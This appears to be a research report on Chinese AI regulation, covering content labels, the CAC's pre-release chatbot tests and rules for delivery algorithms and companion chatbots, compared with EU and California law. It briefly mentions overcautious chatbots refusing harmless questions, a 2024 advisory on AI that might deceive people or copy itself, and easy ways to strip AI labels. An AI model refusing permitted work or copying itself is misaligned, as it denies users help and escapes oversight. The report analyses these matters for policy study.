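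A determined person can defeat the system without much skill. The visible notice is compulsory only at the start of a video, so trimming the first few seconds may remove it. Recording the screen produces a new file without the old metadata. The measures encourage watermarks embedded in the picture, which can be harder to remove, but don't require them. The standard also doesn't require a digital signature on the metadata, although it reserves a space where companies may store one. Once both labels are gone, the platform has to rely on the user to declare that the content is AI-generated or on its own software to detect it.

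The two kinds of label also serve different readers and, like the registry, give the state more information than the public. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan told Chinese media that the measures should limit false and harmful information and help make content traceable. A viewer sees only the notice, but an official investigating a rumour could use the reference number to find the service that made the file and perhaps, through the service's logs, the person who asked for it.

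### Enforcement since September 2025

When the rules began, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu were among the large companies using watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools (Caixin Global, 2025). Zhipu's chatbot showed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to any text a user copied, a sensible precaution because pasted text has no metadata.

The CAC announced its first penalties, against apps, on 25 November 2025. They were warnings, orders to correct violations and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 it acted against people posting content, and TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called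 the February action the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labelling mandate.

In the most telling case, the CAC said on 28 April that it had summoned the operators of three ByteDance products over AI labeling failures: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jiang, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). The measures included inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026). These sanctions are mild for a company of ByteDance's size. But the CAC acted against popular products from a leading Chinese AI company, which is some evidence against the view that the CAC's generative AI rules are mostly a signal to industry.

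Later totals need to be read with care because they mix missing labels with other offences. In early May, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) attributed all 98,000 removals to missing labels, but the entry is an AI-written summary. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026), published a day later, described a campaign against independent publishers for several violations, including missing AI labels and failing to cite sources for posts on current affairs. If both describe the same campaign, 98,000 overstates the removals for missing labels.

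In the second phase of the larger campaign against AI misuse that began in April, officials removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. In the first phase, officials had removed more than 1,300 AI products from sale and taken down nine open-source data sets, according to HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). None of these figures shows what share of AI content on Chinese platforms carries a label, and a rise in penalties could mean either worse compliance or better detection.

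The CAC seems most eager to punish a missing label when it also objects to the content. The February penalties concerned invented stories, impersonations of public figures and fabricated incidents, and many of the May cases involved politics. People who post harmless AI images without a label probably face little risk of a penalty.

### Label laws in the European Union and California

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its first draft already required people who published deepfakes to disclose them, so that duty cannot have come from a campaign over the draft. The duty was one item in a general AI law, not a response to a single scandal. Negotiators later added a requirement that companies that make generative systems mark their output in a machine-readable form. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and both duties are in Article 50.

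Some of their dates have since moved. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but as the law firm Cobalt points out, Article 50 still applied from 2 August 2026. Only systems already on the market before that date got extra time for machine-readable marking. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, this grace period ended on 2 December 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

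The EU leaves more of the method to companies than China does. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code of practical steps. Companies that sign can expect regulators to focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). Article 50 covers the companies that build generative systems and the people or organizations that use them to publish deepfakes or certain texts on matters of public interest. Unlike China's rules, it does not require platforms to check every upload.

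California began earlier and more narrowly, enacting two bills by Marc Berman, a Democratic member of the state assembly, in October 2019. AB 730 restricted deceptive media about candidates in the 60 days before an election unless it carried a disclosure. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported AB 602, which let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes made without their consent. Earlier that year, a slowed-down video that made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi appear drunk had spread widely online. AB 730 and China's audiovisual rules both took effect on 1 January 2020, so China was not ahead of every American state.

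The broader AI Transparency Act, SB 942, came from Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Silicon Valley. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting their own output, put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible label. In China, the visible label is the default for content that might mislead, and users have to ask for its removal. Under SB 942, the detection tool may not reveal personal information about whoever made the content, so officials have no trail to that person like the one the Chinese rules create.

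| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep synthesis regulation | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | CAC |
| China, labelling measures | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | CAC |
| EU, Article 50 | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by older systems | European Commission |
| California, SB 942 | January 2024 | September 2024 | August 2026, moved from January 2026 | Josh Becker |
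| California, AB 853 | February 2025 | October 2025 | January 2027 for large platforms | Buffy Wicks |

AB 853, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, postponed SB 942 and extended the scheme. Large platforms will have to look for standard provenance data in uploaded files and show users what they find. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones will have to offer a way to mark authentic recordings.

Americans also face legal obstacles that the CAC does not. In 2024 California passed two more laws on election deepfakes, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck both down. One conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and the other with the constitutional protection of free speech. Better-organized advocates could not have removed either obstacle by winning over more state legislators.

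Western safety advocates did ask for labels. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published an open letter that is best known for demanding a six-month pause in training the most powerful models but also called for provenance and watermarking systems. By then China's deep synthesis regulation had been in force for two months, the Commission's deepfake duty was almost two years old and California's first law had been through two election cycles. The advocates may have helped with the machine-readable marking that European negotiators added later, but they can't have started any of the earlier rules. The institute still follows the subject. Its *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported on how Anthropic planned to mark text written by its Claude models under the new European duties.

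### Industry standards and the trouble with reposting

Companies had started developing labeling technology before most of these laws existed. Adobe announced its Content Authenticity Initiative with the *New York Times* and Twitter in November 2019. In February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which published its first specification in January 2022. News organizations wanted to prove that their pictures were real, and software companies wanted a format that worked across products. OpenAI and Google joined the coalition's steering committee in 2024.

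Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program attaches a record to the file, stating which tool made the file and what edits followed. The record includes a mathematical fingerprint of the content, and the tool signs the record cryptographically. If someone changes the picture afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. This makes forgery much harder than with China's metadata field, where a signature is optional. The standard does not stop people from deleting the record, and the file then looks like any of the billions that never had one.

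Platforms routinely delete the data that marks content as AI-generated. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 percent of the 516 AI-generated test posts in its audit. Several of the companies had publicly promised to label such content.

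These tests covered Western platforms before the duties in the EU and California applied, so they show what voluntary standards achieved alone. The software companies and broadcasters produced a good format without any law, but a label works only if every platform that handles the file cooperates, and most platforms had little to gain from cooperating. China has required them to do so since September 2025. Repeating the *Post*'s test on Douyin and Weibo would be a better check of whether the requirement works than counting closed accounts.

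## China's pre-release tests for chatbots

Labels tell readers that a machine wrote a text, but the CAC also wanted to control what chatbots say before the public could see any of their answers. Its main instrument is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The CAC published a draft in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. TC260 then designed a test that companies run on their own models as part of the filing procedure.

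### An old procedure for a new technology

The CAC published its draft less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could work so fast partly because it already had a procedure. Angela Huyue Zhang traces the security assessment to two sets of CAC rules, one from 2017 on new technology in online news and one from 2018 on services with "public opinion properties". Article 6 of the draft required companies to go through the 2018 assessment and file their algorithms before offering a generative AI product to the public. Both requirements predated ChatGPT, so the CAC did not need anyone to suggest checking chatbots before release.

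Sun and Zeng (2023) write in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the CAC worried most about generative AI being used to manipulate public opinion and mobilize people with sensitive or false information. The draft also responded to data leaks, fraud and incidents abroad that Chinese media had covered widely, including suicides after conversations with chatbots. News of harm in other countries could evidently reach Chinese regulators without a campaign to publicize it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter had appeared a few weeks before the draft, but the draft contained nothing about loss of human control or weapons of mass destruction.

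### What changed between April and July 2023

The draft is available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), a translation from a Stanford University project. Comparing it with the final text shows what the CAC gave up in three months:

| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | Must be "true and accurate" (Article 4) | Companies take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
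| **Training data** | Companies must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Companies take effective measures to increase these qualities (Article 7) |
| **Forbidden output** | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months (Article 15) | Stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Article 14) |
| **Security assessment** | Every public service (Article 6) | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people (Article 17) |
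| **Profiling users from what they type** | Banned (Article 11) | No ban |
| **Penalties where other laws are silent** | Warning, correction order, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | Warning, correction order or suspension (Article 21) |
| **Issued by** | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

The draft's accuracy duties were the hardest to meet. Chatbots learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the open internet, and they sometimes make things up, so nobody knew how to guarantee that all the text or all the answers were true. A company would have broken the draft rule whenever its chatbot invented a fact. The final version requires only that companies do enough to prevent such errors, which Zhang describes as a shift towards a negligence standard.

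The final Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Zhang considers this exemption extremely important, but it may have changed the draft's scope less than DigiChina's English translation suggests. That translation applies the draft to research and development as well as to public services. Sun and Zeng think this is a misreading, and that the Chinese sentence covered developers only if they also served the public. Either way, a Chinese company may now train a powerful model and use it internally without taking the test. This hardly matters for a content safeguard, because the public never sees the answers, but it would be a serious gap in a safeguard against catastrophic risk.

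Dropping the fine made little difference. Both versions refer violations first to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information, and a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,500) would hardly have deterred a company like Baidu.

The political censorship requirements barely changed. The draft required generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values", and the final version requires providers and users of a service to uphold them. Both versions ban incitement to separatism and the subversion of the state. The final version no longer mentions content that might upset the economic order, but it adds a ban on harming the nation's image. It also drops the draft's ban on profiling users. Overall, the changes eased the requirements on companies, partly by weakening users' privacy protections.

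### Who got the draft softened

Public comments closed on 10 May. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, reports that the CAC approved a final version internally on 23 May, only thirteen days later, but didn't publish it until July. Four groups may have influenced the final version, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The clearest evidence of influence on the rules involves legal scholars. Singer and Sheehan report in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that Chinese academics held roundtables and published articles with specific suggestions for softening the draft, and that the final version reflected many of them. The closest match is Article 17, which limits the security assessment to services that can sway public opinion, as seven scholars had proposed. This is good evidence of influence but not proof, since other people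 may have asked for the same change. The change also had less effect in practice than on paper, since Pi and colleagues found that companies now have to file every AI service that is open to the Chinese public.

Baidu had an obvious motive to seek changes to the draft, because it had released Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier and would have found the accuracy rules very hard to meet. Singer and Sheehan write that Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for changes similar to those the scholars wanted. But the one article they cite there dates from March 2023, before the draft existed, so it can document Ernie Bot's launch but not any lobbying over the draft. Sun and Zeng write that Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk also gave their views, some of them in public, but say only that this input appears to have played a role. The companies very probably lobbied, but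 nobody has shown which provision changed as a result.

The evidence that research institutes tied to the industry ministry, MIIT, influenced the measures is weaker still. Sun and Zeng name them among the contributors but don't link them to a particular change. One of the institutes, CAICT, had recently introduced what Sun and Zeng call China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products. More than forty organizations, including Baidu and SenseTime, had helped draft those standards. The ministry itself signed the final measures.

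The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed directly after the CAC and before the other five agencies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Parts of the final text also suit an agency responsible for growth. Article 3 sets out a "tolerant and cautious" approach, and Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications and shared computing infrastructure. Zhang thinks the text looks like a compromise after intense negotiations in which officials who favored AI development had gained the advantage. The signatures prove that the commission took part, but we can only guess which sentences it asked for because the agencies negotiated in private.

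All four groups wanted a softer text, so probably no single one of them was needed to get it. Even without Baidu, the scholars and the planners would have objected to a rule that no company could obey.

### Thirty-one risks and three sets of questions

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not specify how to carry it out. TC260 set out a method in October 2023 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). It issued a revised version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), at the end of February 2024. A later national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

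The national standard lists about forty organizations as its drafters, all of them Chinese. They include state cybersecurity bodies, a research institute of the police ministry, universities, and companies that have to take the test themselves, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The individual drafters include the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who had responded to the softened Interim Measures with an article arguing that a failure to develop was the greatest threat to security.

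All three versions list the same 31 risks, in five groups. The company writes its own test questions and has to cover every risk:

| Group | Number of risks | What the group covers | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violations of "socialist core values"** | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other illegal content | 50 |
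| **Discrimination** | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other grounds | 50 |
| **Commercial violations** | 5 | Copyright and other intellectual property, trade secrets, business ethics, unfair competition, other violations | 20 |
| **Violations of personal rights** | 7 | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honor, privacy, personal information, other rights | 20 |
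| **Failures in sensitive services** | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine, counseling and finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole question bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company can decide how to distribute the other 870. It should update the bank at least once a month.

Two smaller banks test when the model refuses to answer. One has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other has at least 500 that it must not refuse, which have to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

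The figures have stayed almost the same since October 2023, but their legal force has weakened. The 2024 document made the required refusal rates a condition of full compliance. The 2025 standard moves them to an appendix of reference methods, together with the size of the question banks and most of the sampling rules. Its main text keeps the pass rate for answers and the limit on bad material in a data source. The standard itself is also only recommended, unlike the mandatory standard for labels. But it is meant to support the filing procedure, so a company that ignores the appendix risks trouble with the officials who decide whether to accept its model.

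TC260's October draft said that generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", even though the CAC had dropped a similar demand three months earlier. In the 2024 document, TC260 instead asks companies to reduce errors.

### One chatbot takes the test

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that handles only Chinese text. The limits below come from the 2025 standard, but the company's results are invented.

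1. **Choosing sources.** The company samples 1,000 posts from a web forum and finds illegal or "unhealthy" content in 62 of them. The limit is 5 percent, so it can't use the forum. A news archive with 20 bad items in 1,000 is acceptable, but the company has to check a sample again after collecting the data.
2. **Checking the training data.** The company filters all its data, and employees then read 4,000 randomly chosen items. At least 96 percent must be clean, which allows 160 bad items. Software also checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean.
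3. **Testing the answers.** Employees put 1,000 random questions from the main bank to the model and judge the answers. In a separate round of 1,000, software does the judging. The model needs at least 900 acceptable answers in each round. It gets 940 and 925, so it passes.
4. **Testing required refusals.** The company asks 300 questions that the model must refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent, or 285. It refuses 291 and passes again.
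5. **Testing unnecessary refusals.** The company asks 300 questions that the model must answer. It may refuse at most 5 percent, or 15. It refuses 24 and fails.

The company now has to make its model less cautious while keeping it above 285 on the forbidden questions. Without the fifth step, it could have passed by training the model to avoid anything connected with China. A chatbot like that would be useless for many ordinary purposes and useless to a government that wants people to hear the official account of Chinese history.

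The written thresholds apply to the whole sample and not to each risk, so a chatbot could fail completely on one of the party's most sensitive subjects and still pass. For example, a model might give an unacceptable answer to every question about separatism. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank concern separatism, about 25 of them will appear in a sample of 1,000, and the model is allowed 100 bad answers. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank concern separatism, about 12 will appear in the sample of 300, and the model may miss 15.

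Chinese officials try out the model themselves before they accept a company's filing, and they can ask it whatever they like. The company's own tests are better understood as preparation for that examination.

### Political answers and political refusals

Singer and Sheehan, citing the *Financial Times*, report that special CAC teams ran their own audits of models, with a strong focus on whether the models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

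The Chinese test makes refusal counts, which researchers often start with, a poor measure of this kind of censorship on their own. The standard limits refusals on China's political system and history, which pushes companies towards models that recite the official version of events. These models are under political control just as models that refuse are, but their answers don't raise the count. A better study would also compare the content of the answers, for example by putting the same questions to Chinese and foreign models in both Chinese and English.

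Political training can also spread beyond China. The 2025 standard applies the 90 percent pass rate to the model's own output, before any filtering. A company therefore has to build acceptable behavior into the model and can't pass by putting a list of banned words in front of an untrained one, although it also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for other checks. If the company later publishes the model for anyone to download, foreign users may get that behavior too, even on services that no Chinese official supervises.

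Users who keep asking forbidden questions can lose access. Under the 2024 document, companies were to take action, such as suspending the service, after a user entered three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set the number but requires it to announce the rule.

Singer and Sheehan suggest why officials might still tolerate occasional mistakes. A social media post about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen protests can reach millions of people, while a chatbot's answer normally reaches one, so a few bad answers are less dangerous to the party than a viral post. This would help explain why a government so concerned with public opinion accepts a 90 percent pass rate.

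### How many chatbots have passed

The first approvals came quickly. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received permission to offer their services to the public. The annual figures have risen ever since:

| Period | New filings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 |
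| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 |

Singer and Sheehan, who give the first two figures, see the acceleration as a sign that the government had grown confident it could control what chatbots say. Other changes could also explain it: companies have learned how to pass, more of them are applying, and cities such as Beijing have sped up the procedure. Since the CAC publishes only successful filings, the figures can't show whether the test has become easier.

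The figures do show that the test has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing chatbots, although many observers in 2023 expected it to. The American translators of the 2025 standard, at Georgetown University, consider it unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so often.

### Which parts would be useful elsewhere

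In early 2024 Zhang called China the only country that required a security assessment before companies could launch such services. The government set up this assessment, like the registry, without Western safety advocates. Whether it serves those advocates' goals depends on what it tests for.

| What the test or standard covers | Value outside China |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, privacy, likeness, reputation, mental and physical health, copyright, trade secrets, accuracy in medical and financial services | Protects users and other people in any country |
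| Protection of minors, complaint channels, consent for the use of personal data, a way to opt out of training within four clicks | Protects users in any country |
| Terrorism, violence, pornography, national security, "false and harmful information" | Depends on who defines the terms |
| Subversion of the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, threats to "social stability" | Serves political control |

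Only about three of the 31 risks are purely political, and a regulator in a democracy could adopt most of the others with few changes. The rule on unnecessary refusals would also be useful, because an overcautious chatbot might decline to answer a harmless question about health. But the political risks are in the group that requires the most test questions and keywords, and officials pay special attention to them. The government can also use the vague categories for censorship, since it decides which information is false and harmful.

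The consumer protections place real demands on companies, which must write at least 450 test questions about discrimination even if the CAC cares mostly about subversion. The CAC built the testing procedure for censorship, but it also includes protections that might never have justified such a procedure on their own. As with labels, a country without the censorship motive would need another reason to require tests, and safety or consumer advocates may supply it.

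The tests barely cover catastrophic risks. A chatbot could pass all five steps of the example above without anyone checking whether it can help to build a weapon. The 2024 document advised companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no questions or pass rates for these risks. This advice does not appear in the October 2023 draft or the 2025 standard.

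### Confidence and growth as a rival explanation

So far this account has looked for the people who shaped the test. Singer and Sheehan offer an explanation in which individual scholars and companies matter less. They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

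| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Strict, with the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the shock of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer, with the final Interim Measures |
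| Since early 2025 | Strong again, after the success of DeepSeek | Weak | Uncertain |

If they are right, the government was already inclined to agree with the lobbyists of 2023. If Baidu and the legal scholars had made the same arguments in 2021, when the government was fining technology companies billions of dollars, they would probably have achieved much less. The theory also explains why the economic planners became so prominent in 2023.

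The theory explains the April draft less well. By then ChatGPT had been out for more than four months and the economy was already weak, so the theory predicts a mild text, but the CAC wrote a severe one. Singer and Sheehan say that regulators at first followed their established approach. That is plausible, but it means that economic weakness did not soften the rule by itself. Someone had to tell the CAC that its demands were impossible. The weak economy probably made officials willing to listen, and the scholars, companies and other ministries told them specifically what to change.

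The first period is another poor fit. China's economy was growing steadily then, yet regulation stayed light, apparently because leaders thought the country was behind in technology. That suggests confidence matters more than growth. If so, DeepSeek's success should have led to tighter control, and the label rules of March 2025 and the 2026 campaigns against AI misuse are signs of this. But the national standard for chatbots, published a month after the label rules, had pass rates that were no stricter, and the CAC has since accepted models faster than ever. With only four periods in one country, almost any mixture of events can be made to fit the theory.

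The theory is also about how strict the rules are, not what they are for. In an earlier Carnegie Endowment paper, Sheehan (2023) found that information control was a central goal of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The first two date from the strict period and the third from the softer one. When the economy weakened, companies got relief from the accuracy rules and the fines, but they still had to train their chatbots not to say certain things about the party.

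## Protections for delivery workers and for users of companion chatbots

Two other Chinese safeguards have little to do with controlling information. Article 20 of the 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms protects workers whose hours and pay an algorithm sets. A 2026 regulation protects people who form attachments to chatbots. In both cases officials acted after reports of people being harmed. California and New York passed laws similar to the second safeguard in 2025.

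### How a magazine article led to a rule for delivery riders

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered restaurant meals, mostly on electric bikes and scooters. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated the pay for each trip. The companies competed fiercely and often tuned the algorithms to keep delivery times and pay as low as possible. Many riders were migrants from the countryside who had no proper contract or safety net.

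Sun Ping and other Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying these riders. They drew on American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who had written about "algorithms as culture". In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ("People") turned their research into a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid being late. One rider saw a bus kill another at an intersection and didn't stop, because his own order was already late. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publishing house but is known for risky stories.

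The article went viral, and the companies responded with small changes to their apps. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" delivery time. Many commentators dismissed the changes as cosmetic because they shifted the burden to customers. A leading television anchor called for more government oversight, and state newspapers proposed remedies ranging from changing the algorithms to rewriting the riders' contracts.

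The government took ten months to respond. On 7 July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month the competition authority and the CAC led seven agencies in issuing guidance on riders. The agencies told platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm", to set a minimum for riders' income and to get more riders insured. Article 20 then made part of this a general rule by requiring companies that use algorithms to schedule work to protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and hours. Sheehan is inconsistent about whether the clause was in the CAC's August draft or was added later, but both dates are after the guidance.

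Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted the clause. This is better evidence than he has for the origins of the algorithm registry or the term "deep synthesis". Their account is also plausible, because the CAC monitors and censors online discussion and so notices public anger early.

Riders might have received some help even without the article. In 2021 the party was campaigning against large technology companies under Xi's slogan of "common prosperity", and the competition authority was one of the agencies leading the campaign. But riders' strikes had been increasing for years without having the same effect on regulators as the article. The article probably mattered mainly because it blamed the algorithm, which gave an internet regulator a reason to deal with a labor problem.

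### What changed for the riders

In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Both companies emphasized looser time limits in their public registry entries. Meituan wrote that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest.

All of this information comes from the companies. The longest of four estimates may still be too short, and a registry entry doesn't show how many riders have accidents or how much they earn per hour. Sheehan did not try to measure whether riders' lives had improved, but the anecdotal evidence he had by early 2024 suggested that the work was still grueling and precarious.

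Police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards police arrested a prominent labor organizer. Sheehan considers it typical of the Chinese state to arrest people who organize without permission while trying to remove the cause of the anger. Riders therefore could not safely organize to check whether platforms had really adopted a "moderate algorithm", though they were the people best placed to find out.

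### Why China turned to companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or relative over many conversations. In the best-known case of harm, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months confiding in a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character before he killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024.

Chinese readers heard about the lawsuit almost at once, through reports such as *外媒:美国一青少年因迷恋AI聊天机器人自杀,其母亲提起民事诉讼* (周). In an opinion piece on the website of the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, 黄 said that chatbot companies should protect minors as the games industry does, and asked the government to guide them. China Daily (2025) retold Setzer's story in November 2025, a month before the CAC published its draft rules.

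Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that people in Chinese policy circles frequently cite the Character.AI case. According to Singer and Sheehan, this attention led a Chinese standards body to list addiction to human-like AI among the risks in its September 2025 safety framework, and the draft rules addressed those concerns. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also wrote that extreme incidents had sped up the move to regulate, but they relied on media reports.

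This evidence is less direct than the testimony about the riders because it concerns the policy debate, not the drafters. The CAC's draft cites only Chinese laws as its basis. China also had its own reasons to act. It already limited minors' video game time and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode". The 2023 measures on generative AI included a vague call to prevent addiction, which nobody followed up.

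China had such cases too, though Singer and Sheehan knew of none as widely publicized as the American ones. In June 2025 the website of China's national radio reported that an AI chat app had drawn a 10-year-old girl, who had told it her age, into sexual conversations and encouraged her to cut her wrists (宋 and 温, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*).

Chinese institutions were already working on child safety by then. In October 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China published voluntary guidelines on generative AI for minors. A police research institute, a youth research center, the Beijing Internet Court and companies such as Baidu and Alibaba helped draft them. In the United States, parents' groups and child-safety charities do much of this work.

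China would probably have extended its addiction rules to cover chatbots even without the American deaths. The deaths are more likely to have influenced its detailed duties on suicide. If so, Garcia's lawsuit helped shape a rule in China, where she had no campaign.

### From the draft to the final rules

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It issued the final rules with four other departments on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and they took effect on 15 July.

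The final rules have a narrower scope than the draft, which covered any AI service that simulates a human personality and engages in "emotional interaction". That could have included almost every chatbot. During revision, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, a member of TC260, proposed that the rules apply to conversations meeting at least two of three criteria: the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". The final text instead requires the emotional interaction to be ongoing, and exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research as long as they don't offer such interaction.

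The final rules also loosened the draft's consent requirement for training data. The draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training their models on that user's conversations. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that this requirement would not survive, because almost all the companies train on such data. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

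The draft had also required a human employee to take over when a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan called this logistically complicated, and the scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final rules does not mention this requirement. Companies must instead intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

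The rules became stricter for children. The draft allowed minors to use emotional companionship services with a guardian's consent, but the final version bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18. The final version also dropped a protection for older people, a ban on chatbots that imitate an elderly user's relatives. Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, lists this change and one that weakened parents' control, the removal of guardians' explicit right to have a child's past conversations deleted.

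We do not know who asked for each change. The change on training data suits the companies and the economic planning agency, which signed the final rules. But some companies must have lost customers because of the ban on virtual partners for minors, so officials evidently did not just give the industry what it wanted.

### The Chinese and American duties compared

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. The comparison below uses Latham & Watkins' account of the final Chinese rules and Xin's account of the two American laws.

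| Subject | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling users that they are talking to AI** | All users, with pop-ups for those who seem dependent | Minors, and anyone who might reasonably be misled | All users, at the start and every three hours |
| **Reminders of time spent** | Every two hours of continuous use | A reminder to take a break every three hours, for minors | None |
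| **Emotional dependence** | Companies may not induce it or make it a design goal | No duty | No duty |
| **Suicide and self-harm** | Calm the user, encourage them to seek help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if life is at risk | Refer the user to crisis services, publish the procedure, and report to the state each year from July 2027 | Refer the user to crisis services |
| **Minors** | No virtual partners or relatives, a guardian's consent under 14 for other companion services, and a special mode with time limits | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against urging minors into sexual conduct | No separate duties |
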